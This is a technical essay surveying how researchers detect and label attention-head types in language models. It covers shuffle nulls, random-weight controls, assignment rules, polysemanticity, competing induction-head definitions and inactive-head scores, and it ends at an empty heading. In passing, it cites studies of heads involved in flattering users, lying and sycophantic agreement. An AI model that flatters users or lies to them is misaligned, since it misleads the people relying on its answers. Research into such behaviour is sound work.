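*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tests each head against its own null distribution to find out whether it attends unusually strongly to an instruction at the start of a prompt. The method builds this distribution by shuffling the head's attention weights among the available positions, excluding the current token and the first token, which attracts attention in any case. Each head has to pass the test at the 1% significance level.

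This kind of shuffle tests the rank of the target's weight and ignores its size. Suppose the target is a single position among 200. If it has the head's highest weight, the p-value is about 0.005 whether that weight is 0.9 or 0.009, because a shuffle assigns the highest weight to the target one time in 200.

### Heads with random weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, need no test text at all. Their method, MAPS, reads what a head writes directly from its weights. It multiplies the head's combined value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ by the model's embedding matrix $E$, which turns tokens into vectors, and its unembedding matrix $U$, which turns vectors into scores for the next token:

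$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

Each row of $M$ belongs to one token that the head might read, and the numbers in the row show how strongly the head would then promote every token in the vocabulary. (In most models, MAPS first passes the embeddings through the model's first multi-layer perceptron.)

To look for a relation such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva collect a set $D_R$ of word pairs, such as France and Paris. The relation score is the share of pairs for which the second word is among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens in the row $m_s$ of the first:

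$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}[\,t \in \text{top}_k(m_s)\,]$$

For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary contains more variants of the same word. For copying, where the head promotes the word it has just read, $k$ is 1, or 3 in Llama. A head gets the label if its score reaches 15%. For GPT-2 there are 43 country-capital pairs, so a head needs at least seven correct capitals.

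As a control, Elhelo and Geva replaced every head's matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and standard deviation as the real matrices in that layer. They searched these random matrices for the same relations as the real heads, 20 in all, or fewer in models whose vocabulary lacked enough suitable pairs. In five of six models, no random matrix got a label. In GPT-2 XL, five of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the trained heads. This false-alarm rate of 0.4% per head suggests that about five of the 250 labels, or 2%, could be accidental. The rate already allows for the number of relations, because they tested each random matrix for all of them.

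The false alarms may come from relations with very few distinct answers. Noun to pronoun, for example, matches "Anna" with "she" and "viewers" with "they", so a random matrix that happens to promote "she" could score on many pairs at once. This is only a guess, because Elhelo and Geva do not report which relations the five matrices matched, but it is a good reason to run a control instead of calculating the odds. If each hit were independent, we would expect no false alarms. A given token has a 0.02% chance of being in the top 10 of a 50,000-token vocabulary, so seven such hits among 43 pairs would practically never happen.

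The control does not establish 15% as the right cutoff. Elhelo and Geva tried several values, which they do not list, and chose 15% so that a labelled head would cover a substantial share of the pairs. They acknowledge that the results could also justify a lower cutoff.

The random matrices also differ from real heads in a way unrelated to training. A head in GPT-2 XL passes everything through a 64-dimensional bottleneck, while a random 1,600-by-1,600 matrix has no such limit. The bottleneck makes the outputs for different words more alike, which might increase accidental matches, so random matrices with the same bottleneck would be a fairer comparison.

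### What each comparison can rule out

These methods all produce a cutoff or a p-value, but they rule out different explanations for a high score:

| Comparison | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Many inputs | The trained head and the target | A few unusual inputs raised the average |
| Random target positions | The trained head and the text | The head gives many positions that much attention |
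| Random tokens as text | The trained head and the repeated pattern | The meaning of the words guided the attention |
| Shuffled outcomes | The head's outputs | The link to the outcome is a coincidence |
| Random weights | The architecture and the token embeddings | The score would appear without any learning in the head |

A head can pass one of these comparisons for a reason that another would reveal. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the ten tokens before the current one has a selectivity for the previous token of about 28 in a 256-token text. That is far above what random positions would give, but the head treats the previous token no differently from the other nine.

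*Dead Salmons* shows how much the choice of null can matter. It trained simple classifiers to predict from BERT's internal activations whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than guessing. But classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from 100 such copies. Much of the information was already in the words, and even random layers passed some of it on. The experiment concerns classifiers, but a head score could have the same weakness if the input alone can produce a high score.

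Shuffled outcomes have a similar limitation. In the study by Aamir and Bin Adil, 57% of the first-layer heads in Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their own shuffled cutoffs, compared with 25% in the middle layers. First-layer heads have done little to combine the words of the prompt, so they can carry little information about the model's upcoming decision. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute part of the signal to the wording of the objections, some of which changed the model's answer more often than others. A head that responds only to the wording can therefore predict the outcome better than chance.

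In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) searched the 144 heads of GPT-2 small for those that detect whether a token has appeared before. Four heads had a selectivity between 51 and 146, and the next highest had 2.7. All four passed tests with a Bonferroni correction, and a model with random weights had no such heads. Balogh then fixed the length of the text at 200 tokens and varied how many different tokens it contained. One of the four heads attended to the earlier text for every new token, although new tokens have no earlier match. Because this head attends broadly to earlier text whether or not a token is repeated, Balogh reclassified it despite the tests it had passed, leaving three.

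The four candidate heads were almost certain to pass one of Balogh's tests, even if the selectivity scores were pure noise. Balogh drew 10,000 random groups of four heads and found none with an average selectivity as high as the candidates'. The candidates were the four highest-scoring heads to begin with, so only a draw of those same four could match their average, and that is one of about 17 million possible groups.

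A valid null has to repeat the selection of heads as well as the measurement. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this when searching for the heads through which evidence in a prompt affects a model's answer. Each null trial shuffles the labels and repeats the full search, including the selection of a shortlist of 192 heads and a smaller pool of 48. The real result has to beat the best result the same search finds in the shuffled data.

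Trying several detectors and cutoffs is also a form of selection. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that four heads whose removal harmed the model Gemma 4 31B all ranked in the top 38 of 192 for copying text. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.0013. Allowing for the choice among three head scores and three cutoffs raises the probability to 0.0133, which is still low but about ten times higher.

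The overlap expected by chance also depends on where heads sit in the model. Two kinds of head that both cluster in the middle layers will overlap more than heads drawn at random from the whole model, even if they have nothing else in common. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) therefore shuffles heads only within their own layer when it compares the heads involved in flattering users with those involved in lying. The overlap remained significant in all eight models it tested this way. Shuffling within layers would also suit surveys of head types, since first-token heads are rare in the earliest layers.

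Beating even a suitable null does not show that the model uses what the test found. Besides studying individual heads, Aamir and Bin Adil looked for the sign of an abandoned answer in the running total to which all the heads add their output. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found a pattern that predicted the outcome with a score of 0.632, clearly above its shuffled cutoff of 0.580. When they removed the pattern, the model gave up correct answers 2.1 percentage points less often, but the uncertainty ran from 5.9 points less often to 2.1 points more often, so the removal had no detectable effect.

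## Heads with several roles and rules that allow one label

A head can exceed the cutoffs for several types at once, even when the cutoffs are well chosen, so a survey also needs an assignment rule to determine which labels the head keeps. The survey can keep only the label with the highest score, or it can check the types in a fixed order and keep the first one whose cutoff the head exceeds. It can also let each head keep every label whose cutoff it exceeds.

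The table below applies these rules to six invented heads. The scores are selectivities, the cutoff is 30, and the fixed order is induction, then previous-token, then first-token.

| Head | First-token | Induction | Previous-token | Highest score wins | Fixed order | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 290 | 120 | 2 | first-token | induction | first-token, induction |
| B | 80 | 45 | 5 | first-token | induction | first-token, induction |
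| C | 12 | 150 | 4 | induction | induction | induction |
| D | 60 | 3 | 40 | first-token | previous-token | first-token, previous-token |
| E | 35 | 1 | 500 | previous-token | previous-token | first-token, previous-token |
| F | 20 | 8 | 11 | none | none | none |

If each head gets only its highest-scoring label, there are three first-token heads, one induction head and one previous-token head. The fixed order gives three induction heads, two previous-token heads and no first-token heads. Checking for first-token heads first would give four first-token heads, one induction head and no previous-token heads. Keeping all labels gives four first-token, three induction and two previous-token labels, a total of nine labels on five heads.

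Coverage is five out of six under every rule, because head F fails every test and each of the other heads passes at least one. Xu's figure of 17–19% would therefore be the same under any of them, but the breakdown by type could change a lot.

Giving each head the label with the highest score also requires the scores to be comparable. Xu's local type is at a disadvantage because its score is an average over four positions. A head that puts 0.1 of its attention on each of the four local positions and 0.2 on the first token would get the first-token label, even though it puts twice as much attention on the local positions in total.

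### A first-token head that also does induction

Head L11H14 of Pythia 410M (head 14 in layer 11) has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target. Xu's main classification labels each head by its highest score, so this is a first-token head. By the formula given earlier, the head places about 53% of its attention on the first token and 33% on the induction target. These are averages, so the head might divide its attention this way on every sequence or switch between the two targets.

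When Xu removed L11H14 alone, the number of correct answers on the induction test fell from about 74 out of 2,000 to about 37. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Xu reports no comparison with removing one random head, and accuracy on this test can be unstable. Still, a survey that reports only the first-token label would not show that the head matters for induction.

The rule also changes the count for the whole model. Xu ranked the heads of Pythia 410M by how much their output varies with the input and classified the top 30, only one of them as an induction head. Three of the 30 had an induction selectivity of at least 50, so two of them must have scored higher for something else. Xu's search of all 384 heads found eleven with an induction selectivity above 50.

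Xu reports that heads with several substantial scores are common in larger models. In Pythia 1B, the three heads with an induction selectivity between 30 and 50 probably combine induction with attention to the first token. Xu ignores labels when selecting heads for the induction circuit, but includes a head in the previous-token circuit only if previous-token is its highest score. A head that scores higher on first-token attention is excluded, however strongly it also attends to the previous token. The sizes of the two circuits therefore reflect different assignment rules as well as different cutoffs.

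A head with two close scores can also get a different label depending on where in the text the program measures it. Xu classified heads of the 124-million-parameter model at the last position in the text and then at four earlier positions. Of 14 current-token heads, 11 kept their label at all five positions, as did 7 of 9 previous-token heads. Most of the changes were between these two types.

### Naming a head after its most common pattern

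Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used checks in a fixed order. They studied a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no multi-layer perceptrons. To find out what a head does, they replaced its output with its average output and collected the 1,000 tokens whose prediction suffered most. A program then checked each token against four patterns, in this order:

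1. Induction: the token completes a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
2. Brackets, which the paper calls Dyck patterns: the token closes a bracket, a quotation mark or a construction such as "neither ... nor".
3. Skip n-grams: the token completes a familiar phrase with a gap in it, such as "prevent ... from".
4. N-grams: the token completes a familiar phrase without a gap.

Each token counts towards the first pattern it matches, and the head is named after the pattern with the most tokens, even if that is not a majority. In the paper's example, a head is labelled a bracket head because brackets explain 30% of its tokens, while n-grams explain 20%, skip n-grams explain 10% and 40% remain unexplained. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern missing from their list could explain that 40%, in which case the label would not describe the head's most common role.

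The result also depends on how finely the list divides the patterns. If skip n-grams and n-grams were a single category, that category would tie with brackets at 30% each. The order in which the program checks the patterns matters too, because brackets are a special case of skip n-grams. A program that checked first for a general definition of skip n-grams would find no bracket heads.

Three heads in the trained model received the bracket label. Brackets explained 98% of the tokens for one of them, 43.2% for another and only 23.4% for the third, head 0:7. When Wang and colleagues inspected the tokens by hand, they found that many of the unexplained ones for head 0:7 were brackets that the program had missed, often because it could not tell an opening quotation mark from a closing one. Most of the rest seemed to involve skip n-grams. The inspection showed that the label was reasonable, but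 few surveys of thousands of heads could check their labels this way.

The final classification has two previous-token heads, one current-token head and two induction heads. The other eleven, including the three bracket heads, are "multigram" heads, which help to predict memorised phrases. Coverage is 100% by definition, since every leftover head is given this last label. But ablating these heads tended to harm the prediction of such phrases, which is some evidence for the label.

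### Ten features for each head

A polysemantic head has several unrelated roles. The more common such heads are, the more a survey's choice of assignment rule matters. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, which is that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "this text is about pets". Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer, on the combined output of all the layer's heads just before the output matrix. Each feature's direction $d_i$ therefore consists of one slice per head, and the length of the slice $d_{i,k}$ indicates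 how much head $k$ contributes to feature $i$:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For every head, they took the ten features with the highest share $h_{i,k}$, looked at the texts that activated each one, and judged whether the ten were related. The 144 heads divided as follows:

| Judgement | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
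| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90% figure counts every head outside the first row as polysemantic. Counting the eight heads with minor exceptions as single-role would reduce it to 85%.

All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text and promote words that suit it. The annotator classed the head as polysemantic because the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say it could equally have the single role of tracking context. An annotator with a stricter or looser standard for what counts as unrelated could get a quite different percentage from the same features.

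*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) altered where heads attend and measured the effect on translation accuracy. One head in EuroLLM 1.7B and one in Qwen 2.5 1.5B each improved accuracy whether directed to a particular earlier word or to the position just after it. A survey would treat these as two targets, although the head may be retrieving the same information from both. The study also found heads connected with several language tasks, and suggests that what these heads write has a common component that is useful for all of those tasks. If so, a head that looks polysemantic from its list of tasks may have one general role.

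Kissane and colleagues call their 90% figure a lower bound, because a head whose top ten features are related may still have other roles further down the list. But they also say they may have missed some single-role heads, either because a common theme was hard to see in ten examples or because the autoencoder had learned a misleading feature. Missing such heads would make the figure too high.

A rough calculation shows how large that effect could be. About 80% of features in random samples from each layer were interpretable. Suppose every head had a single role, but each of its ten features had an independent 20% chance of being uninterpretable and so appearing unrelated to the rest. Only 11% of heads would then have ten related features ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), close to the 9.7% in the table. However, about 68% would have at most two exceptions, and the actual figure is 15%. Uninterpretable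 features could therefore explain why so few heads passed the strict test, but probably not why so many had features of several kinds. The top ten features may also be easier to interpret than a random sample, which would weaken the objection further.

Kissane and colleagues confirmed their reading causally for one head, 10.2. Its top features suggested two roles: copying digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and predicting the string of characters at the end of a web address. They built a test set for each task and ablated the twelve heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 increased the model's prediction error more than removing any other head in the layer, on both tasks. This is good evidence that head 10.2 has both roles, but the other 129 heads behind the 90% figure rest on the annotator's judgement of their features. (The paper also used its features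 to separate the roles of two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, and confirmed that difference with further experiments.)

### Several roles from a fixed list

Elhelo and Geva allow each head any number of labels. Their MAPS method, which reads what a head writes from its weights, tests for up to 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. Among the heads with at least one label, the share with labels from two or more categories was:

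| Model | Multi-category share |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11% |

These percentages are far below 90%, but they include only heads with relations in more than one category. A head that maps countries to both their capitals and their languages isn't counted, because both relations are in the same category. For GPT-2 XL, the counts for individual relations add up to 547 labels on about 250 heads, including 112 labels for suppressing the related word.

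The list also limits which additional roles MAPS can find. The list covers only operations that link one token to another, and Elhelo and Geva note that MAPS would miss idioms and features related to position. A head that copies names and also tracks line breaks would have one role in their data. They still found many additional roles in heads that researchers had already named. *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified five heads in GPT-2 small that copy or suppress people's names, and each of them also implemented several other relations.

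Elhelo and Geva conclude that the multi-category share generally falls as models grow, and suggest that Llama-3.1 8B may be an exception because its heads work in groups that share some of their weights. But the two Pythia models have the same share, as do the two Llama models, even though Llama-3.1 70B is almost nine times the size of Llama-3.1 8B. The decline appears only between model families, which also differ in training data, vocabulary and the relations tested. For example, Elhelo and Geva did not test GPT-2 XL on translation relations, or the Llama models on the year that follows a given year, a relation that 47 heads in GPT-2 XL implement.

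A fixed list of relations can itself make heads with several roles appear less common in larger models. Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200, but the number of relations tested is nearly the same. If a larger model spreads these relations over more heads, fewer heads will have two of them, and any roles those heads acquire outside the list will not be counted.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, states the opposite, that polysemanticity appears to increase with scale, but cites no count of roles per head. Xu's observation about larger models also suggests an increase, but the additional role is often attention to the first token, which MAPS cannot detect. The available figures therefore do not settle whether heads in larger models have more roles.

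### The line-width head

An early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is an unusually clear example of polysemanticity. Anthropic researchers first studied it as part of the mechanism by which the model keeps track of the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues then examined the same head on a broad sample of text and found three behaviours:

- Line breaks: the head attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model calculate the width of the current line.
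- Years: the model splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- Split words: the model divides a long word such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second part to the first.

These three behaviours account for most of the examples Luger and colleagues saw. To check whether the behaviours also differ inside the head, they collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it writes most strongly. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the data vary most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. Luger and colleagues regard this as a first check, since clusters can differ in ways that have no effect on attention. They propose a more direct test, not yet carried out, which would build three heads that each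 perform one of the behaviours and show that together they reproduce the original.

A survey would probably describe this head poorly. In two of its behaviours, it attends to the previous token, but only within a multi-token year or word. Its average previous-token score would depend heavily on how often these appear in the test text. On random tokens, the score could be low even though the head reliably attends to the previous token in these cases.

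A list of a head's behaviours can be correct but imprecise. Attention patterns and features both suggested that one head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Another head in the same model looks polysemantic but may not be. It helps select the answer to multiple-choice questions, and on other text it helps classify sentiment and follow a dialogue between two speakers. The features involved in these tasks do not overlap. But principal component analysis produced one continuous cloud, and in every example Luger and colleagues examined, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant. The head's key weights also map the feature for a correct answer close to features for other kinds of relevant content. In the same analysis of the line-width head, a feature for years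 mapped close only to other features about years. The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single general role, though they are not fully convinced. An annotator working from a list of the head's features might well have counted several roles.

### One behaviour across several heads

Polysemanticity, where one head has several roles, can occur without superposition, where one behaviour is spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues explain this by comparing heads with neurons in a multi-layer perceptron. A neuron can write in only one direction. If it responds to both years and line breaks, later layers need information from other neurons to tell which one caused the response, so a neuron with several meanings always involves superposition. A head can write in many directions, so it can use some for years and others for line breaks, and later layers can distinguish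 them from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head works this way or shares its behaviours with other heads.

Superposition can make a survey miss a behaviour. Suppose three heads each put 0.2 of their attention on the same target and copy the same information from it. Together they write as much as one such head with 0.6 of its attention there. With a cutoff of 0.3, the survey would find no heads of this type, and no assignment rule could correct the count because none of the three would qualify for the label.

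Heads can instead form a chain, performing successive steps. In the two-layer model that Wang and colleagues studied, head 1:5 closes brackets, and when the brackets are nested it relies on information from heads in the layer below. Each head in such a chain may have a clear role, so a survey could still label them all correctly.

Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed case of superposition across attention heads in a real language model. Kissane and colleagues offer a possible case, a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely. Three heads in the same layer each account for more than 10% of the variation in this feature, and together they draw on the earlier word "Which". No one yet knows whether any of the three would make sense when studied alone.

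## When detectors for the same head type disagree

Two surveys can use the same name for a type of head but disagree about which heads belong to it, because their detectors measure different things. The clearest evidence concerns inactive heads, which contribute little or nothing to the model's output, and induction heads.

### Two definitions of an induction head

The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that the term has two definitions. Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism, which they found in transformers with two attention layers and no multi-layer perceptrons. In a text of the form A B ... A, it works as follows:

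1. At B, a previous-token head in the first layer attends to A and adds information about A to the vector at B's position.
2. At the second A, a head in the second layer forms a query that matches positions whose preceding token was A.
3. That head therefore attends to B and raises the probability of B as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. A head qualifies if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the probability that the same token comes next.

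Other mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. An earlier head could pass on information about several preceding tokens, so that the induction head looks for a longer match. A model could also find the earlier A and move one position forward. According to the essay, the simple mechanism is incomplete even in two-layer models, where experiments at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, showed that induction heads use many other paths. A high score for a head in layer 28 of a large model is therefore weak evidence about how that head works.

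A further problem, the essay's author suspects, is that some heads do complicated processing on ordinary text and fall back on induction when random tokens leave them nothing else to use. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 all rank in the top 10% for both attention to B and copying. But when the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the name "Mary", heads 5.5 and 6.9 help detect that "John" is repeated, while 9.6 and 9.9 copy "Mary" to the output. In a reply to a comment, the author also mentions heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant text but have low induction scores.

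The evidence on random and natural text is mixed. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found similar distributions of induction scores on random and well-formed inputs in a model that handles speech and text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked heads by how far their behaviour departs from a prediction based on averages. Four induction heads ranked in the bottom third on natural text, but their scores rose more than those of any other heads on repeated text. The two results are compatible because an induction score averages only over positions where something repeats, however rare those are, whereas a score averaged over all text will be low for a head that is seldom needed.

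### How much text has to match

The length of the repeated passage can affect whether a head gets the induction label. Kissane and colleagues noticed that the main features of head 5.1 in GPT-2 small responded to repeats of two or more tokens, while head 5.5 mostly handled shorter ones. To check this without the autoencoder, they measured both heads' induction scores on random tokens with repeats of different lengths. They also replaced one earlier token in real examples of long repeats, so that only the last token still matched.

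| Test | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, one-token match | below 0.3 | about 0.7 |
| Random tokens, longer match | above 0.7 | above 0.7 |
| Real text, match cut to one token | 0.05 (from 0.55) | 0.43 |

With a cutoff of 0.4, a survey using one-token matches would label only head 5.5, while a survey using longer matches would label both heads.

Common tests differ in the length of the matches they contain. When a list of tokens appears twice, the first token of the second copy has a one-token match, the next has a two-token match, and so on. In the 1,000-token list that Bajaj and colleagues use, 998 of the 999 measured positions have a match of at least two tokens. Xu places unrelated filler before each A, so almost every match is one token long. A head that needs a long match could therefore score highly on Bajaj and colleagues' test and poorly on Xu's.

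The ratio cutoff may reduce this effect. In a 256-token text, attention of 0.05 gives a selectivity of about 13, well below Xu's cutoff of 30, while attention of 0.55 gives one far above it. But on random tokens, the score of head 5.1 is known only to be below 0.3, and a score of 0.12 would be enough to reach the cutoff. Xu's test might still label the head if its score is near the top of that range.

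Attention in Mistral-7B is sensitive to match length, as it is in GPT-2 small. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured Mistral-7B's attention on 100 passages of prose, each 2,048 tokens long. It compared the attention on each earlier position with the head's average at that distance, and found that attention rose roughly exponentially with match length, as in earlier work on synthetic data.

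Induction heads also differ in which earlier copy of a repeated phrase they attend to. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. In layer 15, one induction head attended mainly to the most recent earlier copy, another attended most to the first copy, and a third divided its attention about equally among all the earlier copies. When they scrambled the words of the third copy, two heads almost stopped attending to it.

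The usual test has only one earlier copy, so it cannot separate these heads. A test with more copies could, but it might wrongly exclude some of them. For example, at the seventh copy, a head that divides all its attention equally among the six earlier targets gives each about 0.17. With a cutoff of 0.3, the head would fail a detector that counts only the latest target and easily pass one that adds all six.

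### Matches in meaning and sound

The standard score counts only identical tokens as a match. Luger and colleagues found that early induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 often copy literally, while those in later layers increasingly match on something else. Besides the rhyme head, they found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

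When the rhyme head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", the main query-side feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied literally, so this "fuzzy" induction differs from ordinary induction only in where the head attends, and a copying test would not detect the difference.

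*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports a related division in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Token induction heads copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if the word spans several tokens. If "windowpane" is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", a token head about to copy it attends to "window", while a concept head attends to "ane", where the model has information about the complete word.

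To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing random tokens, a word, and the same random tokens again. They took a head's output just before the word would reappear and inserted it into a run whose first half contained different tokens. The head's score was the resulting increase in the probability of the word's second token. A head that raises this probability has probably passed on the whole word, since it acts before the first token has reappeared. For token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the increase for the next token.

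The two rankings shared few top heads, and their scores were not correlated. The researchers then removed the top-ranked heads by replacing their outputs with averages. In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms largely intact, and removing concept heads did the reverse. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Results for removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and a few heads seem to perform both functions. Still, the evidence is strong that "induction head" covers at least two behaviours.

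Even detectors designed for the same behaviour agree only moderately. In Llama-2-7B, the token-copying score correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept-copying score correlated at 0.44 with attention to the end of the word. Attention therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in token-copying scores and about 19% of the variation in concept-copying scores.

Feucht and colleagues also adjust attention for how much there is to read at each position. They multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescale the results to sum to 1:

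$$\tilde a_{i,j} = \frac{a_{i,j}\,\lVert v_j \rVert}{\sum_k a_{i,k}\,\lVert v_k \rVert}$$

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the induction target, and the first token's value vector is a tenth as long as the target's. If attention is weighted by value vector length and rescaled to sum to 1, the target's share rises to 0.71. With a cutoff of 0.3, the head counts as an induction head only if the survey uses this weighting.

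### Attention without copying

The behavioural definition of an induction head requires both attention and copying, but many surveys check only attention. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* checked both and counted seven induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each score alone would have selected about 51 heads, and if the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would be expected to pass both. Most of the heads with the highest attention scores are therefore not among those with the highest copying scores, although the copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the next token and may miss effects that pass through later layers.

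*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for identifying induction heads by attention alone. It cites earlier work that removed heads in order of copying score, starting with the lowest. The model's copying ability declined almost steadily from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to copying. If so, a copying score is a poor way to pick out induction heads.

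By contrast, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for training examples that strengthen induction heads, and the search worked less well when it used only the attention score. These findings are compatible, since copying may be too common to identify an induction head by itself but still be necessary for describing what a head selected by its attention score does.

Different scores may agree on whether a model has induction heads but not on how strong they are. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models on data with varying amounts of repetition. Two head scores gave nearly the same boundary between data that produced induction heads and data that did not. On the most repetitive data, however, the best head was very strong by one score and only moderate by the other. A survey with a high cutoff could therefore find an induction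 head using the first score and none using the second.

### One attention pattern, six scores

Software settings can also change the result. The detector in TransformerLens compares a head's attention pattern with an ideal grid, which for induction has a 1 at each target and 0 elsewhere. The default measure, "mul", is the share of the head's total attention that falls on the targets. The alternative, "abs", adds up the absolute differences between the two grids, divides the total by the number of rows, and subtracts the result from 1.

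If $m$ of the $T$ rows have a target and the head's average attention to those targets is $\bar a$, the scores are

$$\text{mul} = \frac{m}{T}\,\bar a, \qquad \text{abs} = \frac{m}{T}\,(2\bar a - 1)$$

The second formula follows because a row without a target always differs from the ideal by 1, while a row with attention $a$ on its target differs by $2(1-a)$. Both measures therefore rank heads in the same order on a given text, but they need different cutoffs. When a list appears twice, half the rows have a target. To reach a cutoff of 0.3, a head then needs average attention of 0.6 on its targets under "mul" and 0.8 under "abs".

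The software can also exclude attention to the first token or to the current token. These are the scores for the invented head on A B C A B from the beginning, whose average attention to its two targets was 0.6, assuming that "abs" counts excluded cells as exact matches:

| Attention included | mul | abs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| All except first token | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| All except first and current tokens | 0.80 | 0.78 |

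The exclusions help reveal induction in a head that attends to the first token at other positions. But on the same assumption, a head that puts all its attention on the first token scores 0.60 under "abs" once that token is excluded, because five-sevenths of its total error is in the excluded column. It would therefore pass a cutoff of 0.3 without doing any induction.

TransformerLens recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise predictions about how a head divides its attention. If a researcher predicts attention of 0.2 on one target and 0.8 on another, a head with the reverse split gets a perfect score under "mul" but −0.2 under "abs". "Abs" would therefore be useful for finding heads that consistently divide their attention between two targets.

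### Twelve ways to measure inactivity

Surveys often treat first-token heads as inactive because the first token's value vector tends to be small. But a first-token head can still write something useful if that vector is not too small, and a head that attends to several tokens can write very little if their value vectors are small.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 score functions in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Six were basic scores:

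| What the score measures | Sign of inactivity |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High |
| Average entropy of attention | Low (attention on few tokens) |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Small |
| Average length of all value vectors | Small |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Small |
| Average length of the head's output | Small |

The other six divide each of these by the average for heads in the same layer.

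Sandoval-Segura and colleagues first set every cutoff to select about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The two most similar sets had an overlap of 0.58 (shared heads divided by all heads in either set), which means they shared about 73% of their members if they were equal in size. No function shared more than 19% of its selected heads with the first-token score, except that score's layer-adjusted version, and two random selections would share about 10%.

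To find out which heads were really inactive, the researchers set the selected heads' outputs to zero while the model answered questions from MMLU. For each model and scoring function, they tried several cutoffs and recorded the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. This share averaged 4.6% for the first-token score and 12.2% for the best of the other functions. The average length of a head's output, adjusted for its layer, worked best in eight of the 14 models, and the first-token score worked best in three.

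One reason for its poor results is that the attention sink isn't always the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues show that OLMo-2 uses a second sink further into the text and that Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation can also act as a sink, and suggests looking for any token that combines high attention with a small value vector. In multimodal models, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found heads with similarly high sink scores whose removal had opposite effects on performance.

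### How firm is the 12% figure?

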